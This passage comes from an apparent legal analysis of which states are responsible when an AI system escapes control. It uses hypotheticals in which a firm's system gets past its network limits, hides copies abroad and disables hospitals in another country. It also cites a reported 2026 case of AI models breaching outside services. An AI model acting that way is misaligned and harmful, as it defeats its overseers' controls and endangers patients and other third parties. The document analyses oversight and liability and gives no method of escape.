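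Knowledge is harder to prove than influence. The Court did not treat general knowledge of hatred in Bosnia as enough. It dated Serbia's awareness from a specific event, the decision to occupy Srebrenica, and looked at what particular people had told Milošević. Officials in every country with a large AI industry know that systems sometimes escape, but by the same reasoning C would need to have known something specific about this system, such as a test in which it got past its network limits or a report that it had already entered another company's computers.

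C would probably not need to show that A foresaw an attack on hospitals in particular. Serbia's leaders could not have known the scale of the massacre with certainty, but the Court held it was enough that they might have surmised it. A report that the system was breaking into outside networks would give A reason to expect serious harm to somebody, but a report that it sometimes gave false answers would not.

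### The objection that the judgment concerns only genocide

C would have difficulty using this reasoning because the International Court of Justice expressly limited it. The Court said it was not setting a rule for every treaty that includes a duty to prevent something, let alone deciding whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating international law. It noted that similar duties in treaties on torture, terrorist bombings and attacks on diplomats vary with the treaty's wording and the acts to be prevented. A would add that genocide is among the gravest crimes, that states have promised by treaty to prevent it, and that no treaty contains such a promise about escaped software.

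C can answer that the duty comes from Corfu Channel or another source, and that it uses the 2007 judgment only to explain what a duty of prevention involves. Some of the Court's reasoning was general. The Court relied on Article 14 of the ILC Articles, which covers obligations to prevent events in general, for the rule that a breach occurs only when the harmful event does. It also said that it would still have to refer, where necessary, to rules that apply beyond the Genocide Convention.

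Mackenzie-Gray Scott goes further, proposing that due diligence could become a general rule of state responsibility, built from the standards that already exist in particular fields, much as the International Law Commission built some of its Articles. Under such a rule, C would not have to argue by analogy from a judgment about genocide. But he presents this as a direction for legal practice to take, and acknowledges that the conventional view ties due diligence to particular obligations.

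The objection means that the judgment alone is not enough to rely on, but it weakens the Court's method less. The requirement that a state make reasonable efforts, without guaranteeing success, suits almost any duty to control private conduct. The influence test is more debatable when it extends a state's duty to people abroad, and a court might not apply it that far outside genocide. C does not need that extension, because the firm is on A's territory and under A's law. C most needs the constructive knowledge standard but can be least sure that a court would apply it, since a court might demand more vigilance against genocide than against a fault in a computer program.

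### The hospitals after an ignored warning

Suppose A owes C a duty of this kind. On 1 March a government evaluator tells A's technology ministry that the firm's system has twice got past its network limits during tests and entered an outside company's computers. She recommends suspending it. The ministry has the power to suspend it but only files her report. On 20 March the system escapes to the rented machines in B, and the next day it disables the hospitals.

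The attack is still not A's own act, because ignoring a report does not amount to instructing the firm, and nobody in the ministry controlled the system while it ran. But A has probably broken its duty to prevent the harm. It knew of a serious risk, it could have suspended the system, and it did nothing for nearly three weeks. The breach occurs on 21 March, when the attack disrupts the hospitals. A cannot defend itself by saying that the firm might have ignored a suspension order.

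C also has a much better claim to compensation than Bosnia had. A court could conclude with reasonable certainty that the system could not have escaped on 20 March if the firm had switched it off on 2 March. A's best reply would be to prove that the system had already hidden a copy of itself abroad in February. Shutting down the firm's machines would then not have prevented the harm, and C might receive only a declaration that A was in breach.

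Even then, C could claim for part of the damage, because the Court asked "whether, and to what extent" the injury resulted from the breach. If a warning from A on 2 March would have given one hospital time to disconnect its most important machines, C could argue that A owes compensation for that hospital, though not for the others.

### The hospitals without a warning

Now suppose A has no evaluators and does not require firms to report incidents. The firm's engineers notice the two test failures and tell nobody outside the company. A's officials first hear of the system on 21 March, when C's embassy calls to say the hospitals are down.

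A did not know of the risk before that call, and the engineers' knowledge does not count as A's. C would have to argue that A should "normally" have learned of it, a standard that invites comparison with other governments. If most countries with large AI developers require incident reports, A's failure to do so looks careless. If few do, A can say that it was as attentive as other governments, and C would probably lose its claim for the damage done before the call.

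A's duty to act would then begin with the embassy's call. If A makes the firm revoke the system's access keys within the hour and sends C everything the engineers know, A has probably done enough, even if the system later disables two more hospitals. If A takes a week to find out which ministry is responsible, it could be in breach for the damage that continues or spreads during that week.

C would find it very difficult to get compensation for the first day's damage, even from a court that thought A should have required reports. C would have to prove that the engineers would have reported the failures, and that officials would have understood them and ordered a shutdown before 20 March. Bosnia lost its claim for compensation because it could not prove what one general would have done under pressure from Belgrade.

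## How much care dangerous activities require: from space law to the 2025 climate opinion

The treaties on outer space make a government pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, however careful it was. No treaty does the same for AI, so to claim for its hospitals, State C has to show that State A took too little care. That means proving what A's officials knew and whether they could have stopped the system. Since 2001 the International Law Commission and several courts have described in some detail what a careful government does about dangerous activities, mostly with pollution in mind.

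### Who pays when a satellite falls

Article VI of the United Nations' 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of "non-governmental entities". It also requires private space activities to have a state's authorisation and continuing supervision.

Lawyers disagree about how far this departs from the ordinary rule that a company's conduct is its own. On the traditional reading, a state answers for its nationals' space flights much as if it had flown them itself. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) says this reading matches state practice. The Soviet Union, which had originally wanted to ban private space activity, drafted the treaty article, and the United States accepted it with one small change of wording. On the rival reading, "national activities" are only those that the general rules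 already attribute to the state, and a government only has to authorise and supervise the rest.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, both readings are likely to produce similar results, because a state that overlooked a company's violation would face a claim that it had failed to supervise. The results would differ more after an accident at a well-supervised company, because the state would still be responsible under the traditional reading but might not be under the other.

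Article VII separately makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches it, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that the article does not explicitly require fault, or even a wrongful act.

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), or Liability Convention, set out the rules in more detail. Governments began signing it in 1972. A launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. It is liable for damage to another country's spacecraft only if it was at fault. Its only defence against absolute liability is to prove that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and it loses that defence if its own activity broke international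 law.

If a treaty on the same pattern covered AI, with data centres in place of launch sites, B would be liable because the system ran from its territory. A would also be liable if the treaty counted the firm's launch as A's. If both were liable, C could demand the whole sum from either and leave them to divide it. But the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Under a treaty with the same definition, the host state might not be liable for a system that only copied confidential files.

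### What Canada recovered for Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, which Japan's space agency (JAXA) reprints in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning. Later on the day of the break-up, the Soviet ambassador said there should be no sizeable hazard, because the reactor's design ensured that it would be completely destroyed on re-entry. All but two of the fragments recovered were radioactive, and some were lethally so.

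The search and clean-up lasted until October 1978 and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, made up of C$4.41 million of the C$12.05 million it had spent by 20 April and C$1.63 million of the C$1.92 million it spent afterwards. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada left out staff and equipment costs it would have paid anyway, and asked for no interest.

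Canada relied mainly on the Liability Convention. It argued that radioactive debris that makes land unfit for use is damage to property, and that the clean-up had restored the land as nearly as possible to its earlier condition, which is the convention's measure of compensation. It also argued that the satellite's intrusion violated Canadian sovereignty, and that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for high-risk activities. State C would like to use this last argument because it does not depend on a space treaty.

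After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and little more than a fifth of the total cost. The *Protocol between the Government of Canada and the Government of the Union* (1981), on the website of the UN space office (UNOOSA), calls this a "full and final settlement". The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability, and no tribunal ruled on Canada's general principle.

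The settlement is therefore poor evidence that states must pay for harm from dangerous activities even when they are not at fault and no treaty requires it. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion makes that position harder to defend. The court said that states had not accepted a related idea, that the polluter should pay, as applying directly between them unless a treaty specifies it.

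### The 2001 articles on prevention

The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), or prevention articles, are a second set by the International Law Commission and contain a duty to prevent harm, which the ILC Articles do not. They place duties on the "State of origin", the state where people plan or carry out the dangerous activity. If the firm trains its system in A and runs it in B, A is the state of origin for the training and B for the running.

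Governments have not made these articles binding. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page lists no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the project for the Commission, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The articles are influential because courts use them to work out what due diligence means.

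#### A small chance of disaster

The duties apply only to activities with a risk of significant harm abroad, and the International Law Commission (2001) measured risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the harm. Its definition covers both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, a lower threshold than the Trail Smelter tribunal's. The duties could still apply to an AI system that is very unlikely to escape its limits if an escape might shut down hospitals across a country.

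The test is what a properly informed observer would have known, so the firm's own belief that its system was safe is not decisive. An activity can also become risky after it begins. The International Law Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and added that new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in an existing structure. Similarly, running a system that looked harmless when A approved it could become a hazardous activity once researchers showed that the system could get past its network limits.

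A state must also look for risks it does not yet know about. The Commission said the duty continues over time and includes identifying which activities are dangerous. This helps C in the version of the hospital case where A has no evaluators and first hears of the system from C's embassy. A could reply that a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, a principle the Commission accepted. That reply would be weak if other firms' systems had already escaped in similar ways.

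#### Permission, assessment and notice

The prevention articles require a state to authorise a hazardous activity before it starts, and to authorise any major change to it. The rule also covers activities already under way when the state took on the duty. If the operator breaks the conditions of the authorisation, the state must act, if necessary by withdrawing it. A new round of training that greatly improved an AI system's hacking skills would probably count as a major change.

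Before it decides, the state needs an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. The firm may carry out the assessment, but the International Law Commission presumed that the state would appoint a body to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that body's conclusions. So a government that let an outside laboratory approve AI systems could not easily blame the laboratory for a careless approval.

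If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their answer. Those countries may ask for consultations but cannot veto the project. This procedure suits a dam or a chemical plant, whose neighbours are easy to identify. An AI system with internet access could reach almost any country, and a firm may replace a model in less than six months. Something like a public notice to all governments would be more workable, but the articles do not provide for one.

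When private companies carry out the activity, the government has to set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but need not run the operation itself. The Commission cited the Swiss company Sandoz's pollution of the Rhine in 1986. The Swiss government later acknowledged responsibility for not regulating its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the accident. C would accuse A of much the same failure.

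### Does harm through a network count?

The prevention articles cover only harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policies, such as a rise in interest rates that hurts a neighbouring state's exporters. It explained that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must follow from that quality by a law of nature, without an intervening policy decision.

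State A would argue that this excludes the harm to the hospitals. Heat or smoke from a data centre would be a physical consequence. But a program disables a foreign computer through its instructions and the response of that computer's software, which is very different from fumes drifting down a valley.

C can argue that the Commission's reason for the limit does not apply here, because nobody in A adopted an economic policy that happened to hurt C, and the machines that failed were physical objects on which patients depended. C can also use the Commission's example of stored weapons. Stockpiling weapons does not by itself cause a war, because somebody must still decide to use them, but it carries a risk of accidental explosion. An AI system that escapes without anyone's decision is more like the explosion. If a criminal stole the system and aimed it at the hospitals, the comparison would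 favour A.

The wording of the prevention articles favours A, but their purpose favours C. A court could reasonably decide either way on disabled medical equipment, but it would struggle to fit data theft within the articles. C would do better to rely on a duty from another source, such as Corfu Channel, and cite the articles only as evidence of what a careful government does.

### Assessment and vigilance in the courts, 2010 to 2015

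Courts have given parts of the prevention articles firmer authority. In Pulp Mills, Argentina sued Uruguay over mills on the river that separates them. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". So an AI safety statute would not protect A if A had no inspectors to enforce it. The Court also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project could significantly harm a shared resource, but it left each state to decide what the assessment must contain.

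In a 2011 advisory opinion on companies that mine the deep seabed with a state's sponsorship, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a sponsoring state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even while the science is uncertain. This standard requires states to pay attention earlier than the 2007 genocide judgment did, because a plausible indication is less than a serious risk. If the same standard covered AI, a single test in which the firm's system got past its network limits might require A to ask questions.

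In the 2015 judgment on Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice extended the duty to assess from industrial projects to other activities that may cause significant harm across a border. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River without a proper assessment, and the Court found a breach even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. C could use this finding before any hospital failed, because a state can breach the duty as soon as it lets a dangerous project begin without an assessment. The duty to prevent in the 2007 judgment did not allow a claim that early. C would probably win only a declaration, but that would put A on notice.

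### What the 2025 climate opinion requires

The International Court of Justice drew these cases together in its climate opinion. It said that the standard of due diligence becomes more demanding as harm becomes more probable or more serious, and that it may also rise with new scientific knowledge. For climate change, it called the standard "stringent" and required heightened vigilance.

A would resist applying that word to AI. The Court gave reasons specific to the climate, namely that science has indisputably established the risk and that every state contributes to it and suffers from it. Experts agree much less about how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster. C should therefore rely on the sliding scale, which the Court stated for environmental harm in general, and argue about where a particular system belongs on it. A system proven able to break into networks would call for more care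 than one that sorts photographs.

The opinion also says that a state's failure to regulate private emitters can be its own wrongful act. The Court required rules that cover private as well as public operators, with effective enforcement and monitoring. The state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess the danger and use readily available technology that can reduce that danger. A government that knew of a cheap and reliable way to keep AI systems off outside networks, but did not require its firms to use it, would have trouble defending itself.

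C may also be able to cite non-binding standards. The Court said that a state must take current standards into account, and that these may include recommended technical practices. If most leading AI firms tested whether their systems could escape, and A let one firm skip the test, C could point to the common practice even though no treaty required the test.

How much a state must do depends on its means. A rich country with a large AI industry can hire engineers and train regulators, while State B may have little besides cheap electricity and a data centre. The Court accepted that a state may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm if it lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information, but limited means do not excuse undue delay or a complete lack of effort.

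The Court kept the requirement that defeated Bosnia's claim for money, a "causal nexus" (quoted from the opinion by China Daily) between the breach and the harm. A court must assess this on the facts of each case with the help of scientific evidence. Causation would be easier to prove for the hospitals than for a rising sea, because investigators may be able to trace the damage to one program from one firm. But C would still have to prove that better regulation would have prevented the damage.

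All these cases concern the environment, which does not include a hospital's computers. The Court traced the environmental duty partly to Corfu Channel, where the danger was mines, so C can argue that the environmental cases develop a wider principle. A can answer that courts needed decades of treaties and judgments to develop that principle for rivers and the atmosphere, and that states have agreed on far less about software.

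### A checklist for a developer state

We can work out from these sources what A would need to show if a court applied the environmental standard to AI. The authorities in the table concern pollution and other physical hazards, and no international court has yet applied any of them to an AI developer.

| Step | Authority behind it | What is still a proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of dangerous systems, with fresh approval for major changes | Moderate: the prevention articles require it, but they are not a treaty | A licence for training or releasing powerful models |
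| Testing before approval | Strong: Pulp Mills, Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and the climate opinion require assessment | Which tests to run, who runs them, and which result blocks a release |
| Inspection and enforcement | Strong: Pulp Mills and the climate opinion | Government evaluators inside firms |
| Incident reporting to a regulator | Indirect: duties to monitor and to seek information | Fixed deadlines, and reports of near misses |
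| Warning other countries | Strong for a known danger, from Corfu Channel; otherwise it depends on the risk | Advance notice of new models |
| Power to halt an activity | Moderate: the prevention articles on ending an authorisation, and the duty to enforce | A compulsory shutdown mechanism, or a waiting period between models |
| Payment without fault | None without a treaty | Strict or pooled liability |

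Incident reporting is important, but none of these cases directly requires companies to report near misses. Without a reporting rule, A cannot obtain the information it needs if only the firm holds it and may keep it secret. Such a rule also costs little compared with licensing, so a government without one would find it hard to argue that it lacked the means.

The power to halt also follows from the others. If A's inspectors found that the system kept connecting to outside machines but they could only write to the firm, A would have monitoring without enforcement. A would need the power to suspend that particular system in time, but not to stop all AI development.

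Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go beyond the checklist. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still debated. The International Court of Justice gave it a smaller role in 2025, as a guide to how much care a state must take once it has a duty to prevent harm. On that view, precaution could require A to test a system sooner, but C would still need another legal basis for A's duty to prevent harm.

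### Proposals for strict and pooled liability

A state could follow the whole checklist and a system might still escape. C's patients would suffer the same harm, but C would have no claim against A under due diligence. Several writers want to close this gap with strict liability, which makes someone pay for damage however careful they were.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous under American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, because a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. Porcaro wrote after OpenAI's models had breached several outside services in July 2026, and argues that advanced AI poses the same kind of risk. Under this proposal, the company hosting a model and the customer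 using it might each be liable for the full damage, and a jury would not have to decide what reasonable care in AI research looks like.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. Hospitals whose machines were ruined would therefore fit it better than a company whose files were leaked. The proposal would also make firms pay rather than states. If A adopted it, C's hospitals might recover their losses in A's courts without a dispute between governments, and A could cite the law as evidence of its care.

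The International Law Commission's 2006 *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* recommend that states ensure prompt compensation for victims of hazardous activities and make operators liable without proof of fault. The principles build on the prevention articles and, like those articles, do not bind states.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines ways of pooling the cost of a disaster, since a single firm may be unable to pay for it. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators strictly liable, required them to buy private insurance up to a limit, and backed this with a federal guarantee. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people for vaccine injuries regardless of fault, including in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could combine the two approaches, with insurers paying first and governments covering the rest.

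The main objection to the governments' share is Tran's warning that public guarantees could leave profits with private firms while taxpayers bear the losses, and could encourage firms to take more risks and states to weaken their rules. Governments had a clear public reason to support vaccination in a pandemic, but much AI development serves commercial interests. Tran finds public money easier to justify where the government deploys the system or benefits directly from it. A fund could partly answer the objection by charging riskier firms more, if the risk could be measured well enough to set the price.

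Tracing an AI system to the state that hosted it would also be difficult. The UN had a record of Cosmos 954's launch, one of the fragments had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. But an escaped AI system can copy itself, and strangers can modify and rerun a model whose files are public. A treaty would have to specify whether A still pays for a copy that someone in a fourth country has retrained. This would matter more under strict liability, because A could no longer defend itself by showing that it took care.

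Tran recommends no particular institution, because competition between AI powers makes a binding agreement unlikely. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the space treaties during the Cold War, so rivalry need not prevent such an agreement. But in 1972 governments carried out most launches, and each could expect another's debris to land on its own territory. A country with most of the leading AI firms might expect to pay compensation far more often than it received it, so it would have less reason to sign.

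## Harm through computer networks: the dispute over due diligence since 2013

An escaped AI system would probably do most of its damage through computer networks. If the law required every state to stop harmful activity on computers in its territory, State C would not have to argue by analogy from cases about smelters and rivers. Governments have discussed such a duty at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing that it exists.

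In 2013 a UN group of government experts accepted for the first time that international law, and especially the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The group also recognised some expectations about due diligence, according to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a UN study of the later negotiations. Governments still dispute whether those expectations are legal obligations.

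### The UN norm

In 2015 another expert group agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. A third group explained in 2021 that this norm applies once a state is aware of the wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The state should then take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

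Governments chose to make the norm voluntary. In July 2025 the UN OEWG, a working group open to all member states, reaffirmed it as one of 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms". C therefore could not claim that A had broken the law merely by ignoring the norm, but could still cite it as evidence of what governments expect from a careful state.

The wording also makes a claim about AI harder, because normally only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act, and the hospital system was not acting for anyone. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online legal guide hosted by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies a test to private hackers based on whether their conduct would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. C could apply the same test to the AI system.

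The 2025 negotiations did not settle whether a binding duty exists alongside the norm. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes their main outcome as an agreement to create the UN's first permanent body on cyber security, where the debate continues. The International Law Commission also took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025. Its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first report that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, dates that report to 4 March 2026.

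### The Tallinn Manual 2.0

Independent lawyers have gone into more detail than governments. Twenty experts wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which sets out 154 rules. It isn't legally binding, but governments often borrow from it. *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle* (Patrick, 2019) explains and criticises the manual's two rules on due diligence.

Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing others to use its territory, or computer infrastructure under its control, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and produce "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation.

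#### Harm and knowledge

The experts took their threshold of harm from environmental law and rejected a minority's proposal for a lower one. Disabling hospitals would very probably meet the threshold they chose. The Netherlands has said that the harm need not be physical, and the Czech Republic gives serious effects on medical facilities as an example. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, so an AI agent that only read some files on a government statistics site might not cause enough harm.

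The experts accepted that a state can breach this duty without actual knowledge if it should have known, which answers, for this duty, the question Corfu Channel left open. But they expected this to be hard to prove, and judged a state by what a reasonable government would have discovered in the circumstances. Norway adds that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than something new and sophisticated. A and B would have a better excuse for missing an AI system that devised its own way into the hospitals than for missing a familiar virus.

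#### Measures before and after an escape

A state that knows of an ongoing operation must take all feasible measures to end it. It can choose the means, and may delay if waiting would stop the operation more effectively. A state with little technical skill may have to hire a private company. On this reading, B could not leave the firm's program running just because its own officials did not know how to remove it.

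The experts required much less of a state before an operation begins. The state has to act only when it is reasonably sure that someone has taken material steps towards carrying it out. The experts read "prevent" to mean "stop", and found no duty to strengthen a country's networks or remove legal obstacles to action.

This suits a criminal plot better than a laboratory accident. An evaluator might tell A's ministry that the firm's system keeps getting past its limits before anyone has taken a step towards attacking a hospital. A could then do nothing about the report and argue that Rule 7 did not yet apply. Ireland would require earlier action where a state is aware of an identifiable risk, but its example also concerns people who intend to carry out harmful operations.

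Buchan, in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm*, reads customary law more strictly. On this reading, states have an obligation of result to have the laws and institutions needed to prevent and punish harmful activity. A could then be in breach because it had never given any regulator the power to suspend a dangerous system. Buchan's version of the duty makes more sense for AI developers than the Manual's, because most useful precautions come before the escape.

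### Which governments accept a binding duty

By June 2025, 32 countries, the European Union and the African Union had published positions on international law in cyberspace, according to a count by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. These positions are evidence of whether a customary rule exists.

The African Union treats due diligence as an obligation that applies online, as do Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. CCDCOE also counts Australia in this group, although Australia wrote only that a state "should" take reasonable steps. China takes a similar but broader position, that states must not knowingly allow activities that undermine "national security or interests".

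The supporters' main legal argument is that a state with authority over the computers in its territory must also protect other states from their misuse. The Tallinn experts added that an existing customary rule applies to new technology unless states have excluded it. The practical argument is that victims often cannot prove who was behind an attack. Estonia warned that injured states would be defenceless if other states did not have to act against harmful activity coming from their own territory.

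The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation. The United Kingdom drew a similar conclusion from the UN norm, arguing that states would not have called it non-binding if a customary rule already existed. That inference is doubtful, since governments may agree on a voluntary text because they disagree about the law. Canada, which is undecided on whether a binding duty exists, says that the norm does not rule one out.

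Israel made a more substantial objection in 2020. It argued that in environmental law a state usually controls or at least oversees the source of harm, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. States' computer emergency teams already help each other, but they do so voluntarily. Israel's argument is a good reason for caution about applying due diligence to anonymous hackers. It is less convincing for a large AI developer, which has a known address, employs identifiable engineers and needs a great deal of computing power, so a government can oversee it much as it oversees a power plant.

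The published positions also differ on what the duty would require:

| Government | Does it accept a binding duty online? | Knowledge required | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | The state knew or should have known | Effort depends on the state's means |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | The state knew or should have known | It must at least inform the injured state |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes | "Should have known" can be enough | Covers some risks before an operation starts |
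| Italy (2021) | Yes | Not specified | No general duty to share information |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | The state knew or should have known | No general duty to prevent cyber operations |
| Canada (2022) | Undecided | The state knows of the activity | Even a state with limited skills should respond once aware |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not convinced | Actual knowledge only, if a duty exists | Reasonable steps within its capacity |
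| United States (2021) | No | Notice of the activity | The state "must take reasonable steps" once notified |

The American position matters most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. C could rely on its last sentence. If C notified the United States that an American firm's system was attacking its hospitals, the United States could hardly say that it need do nothing, although it might deny that "must" referred to a legal duty. C's first step against any host should therefore be a prompt and specific notice, which would prove the host's knowledge even to a government that rejects constructive knowledge, as New Zealand did in 2020.

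### Sovereignty as a rule that states can breach

C's claim also depends on whether the harm violated one of its rights, most obviously its sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual, a state breaches another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to government, as EJIL:Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) explains.

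Austria, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Iran, Japan and many others treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The United Kingdom rejected this view in 2018 and regards sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervention. A senior lawyer at the US Department of Defense partly agreed. Gronke and Steinbrecher found that states at the UN had not reached consensus by 2025, although they broadly accepted that a cyber operation that falls short of a use of force may be contrary to sovereignty.

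It is unclear whether a private accident by itself breaches sovereignty, because lawyers disagree about whether anyone but a state can do so. The dispute still affects a due diligence claim, because CCDCOE asks whether private conduct would have been unlawful if the state had done it. Here, the question is whether A's own army would have acted unlawfully by shutting down the hospital computers. Most governments with a published view could answer yes, because the Tallinn experts agreed that a computer's loss of function counts as damage. The experts disagreed about how severe the loss must be, for example whether it must force the owner to reinstall the operating system.

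On the British view, C would need to rely on another rule. The ban on intervention would not cover an accident, because it requires coercion, and coercion requires intent. A could then argue that the system had violated no right of C's and that A had no duty to stop it.

Governments that accept the rule still disagree about data theft. France would treat any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state as a breach. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, New Zealand's updated position does not treat every unauthorised intrusion as a violation. If an AI agent copied files from a government server, France could therefore have a stronger claim than New Zealand. Lawyers have also begun to ask whether a state can unintentionally breach another state's sovereignty through its own AI.

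### A duty to monitor

A government that does not monitor its networks will often learn too late that someone is misusing them. Okwori therefore argued in November 2026 that a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure is the most important step towards preventing cyber harm. Patrick had earlier criticised the Tallinn experts for rejecting such a duty. The experts also said that monitoring affects whether a state has knowledge of an operation, which adds to the incentive not to monitor.

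Most governments that discuss general monitoring reject it, even when they accept a binding duty of due diligence. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway say that states need not watch all activity on their networks. Austria adds that due diligence is no excuse for infringing human rights. Watching a whole country's traffic would expose private messages and give officials surveillance powers they could easily use for other purposes. Okwori notes the privacy concerns but leaves them aside.

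The other objection is cost. In its position, the African Union stresses that developing countries lack money and technical expertise. State B, for example, might not have the staff to inspect what passes through its data centre. A universal duty would either put many such countries in breach from the start or force them to buy monitoring from richer states and foreign companies.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* (2026) proposes instead that states be required to adopt the highest security standards they can afford. A claimant would no longer need to prove that the state knew of a particular attack. The paper concedes that poorer states would remain more vulnerable and that many attacks would still be untraceable. The proposal would also be new law, because the existing duty, so far as states accept it, depends on the state's knowledge.

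For AI, the privacy objection is much weaker if the monitoring covers only a developer's most powerful systems. Without reading citizens' email, A could require the firm to record a test system's outside connections and report any attempt by the system to get past its limits. Costa Rica already rejects general monitoring while recognizing a duty of reasonable vigilance over networks. Under that approach, A would have to pay close attention to a few laboratories that it had reason to think dangerous, which seems a fair burden for a country that hosts them.

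### When several states host the system

Suppose that traffic between the firm's system in B and the hospitals in C passes through a fourth country, State D. The duties of A, B and D would differ, even if all three accepted that due diligence is binding.

#### Server state B

The existing duty applies most easily to B because the harmful program is running on its territory. Norway says the duty applies whether the people responsible are in the country or use its machines from abroad. The Netherlands says it may ask another country to shut down servers that are attacking the Netherlands, whether or not a state is behind the attack. B can therefore have a duty to act without knowing who built the system or why it escaped.

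B may know nothing before C calls, but it must then at least investigate and, if C is right, have the data centre disconnect the machines. If thousands of other customers depend on the same computers, a short delay to find the right ones could be reasonable. Austria gives a similar example, in which a state breaks its duty by refusing to investigate a hacker group after the victim has traced an attack to the state's territory.

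#### Developer state A

A could argue that nobody is using its territory because the program is running in B. The Dutch position also covers cyber activities by people in a state's territory, and the Irish position covers people within a state's jurisdiction. Both would apply while engineers in A were operating the system. Once it has escaped their control, C would have to argue that the harm still came from A because the firm built and started the system there.

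Costa Rica's position gives C a better argument. Costa Rica accepts a further duty to prevent significant cross-border harm from a state's territory or jurisdiction, and applies it to non-physical harm caused through computers, whether or not the original activity was lawful. On this view, A's duty would cover the system's development and would not end when the system moved abroad. This view would also avoid the 2001 prevention articles' limit to "physical consequences". Norway similarly extends the duty on hazardous activities to cyber operations, but the positions of two governments are not enough to establish customary law.

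A may therefore have done more than B to make the accident possible, yet be less clearly covered by the rules written for cyberspace. C should rely on those rules mainly for claims about A's conduct after the escape, such as a claim that A did not make the firm revoke access keys or share what its engineers knew. For A's failures during training, C would have a stronger claim under the wider duty to prevent harm from hazardous activities.

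#### Transit state D

The UN norm covers activity that passes through a state as well as activity that starts there, and Australia's position covers operations "routed through" its territory. But the programme for a UNIDIR event in July 2026 still listed the role of transit states among the unsettled questions.

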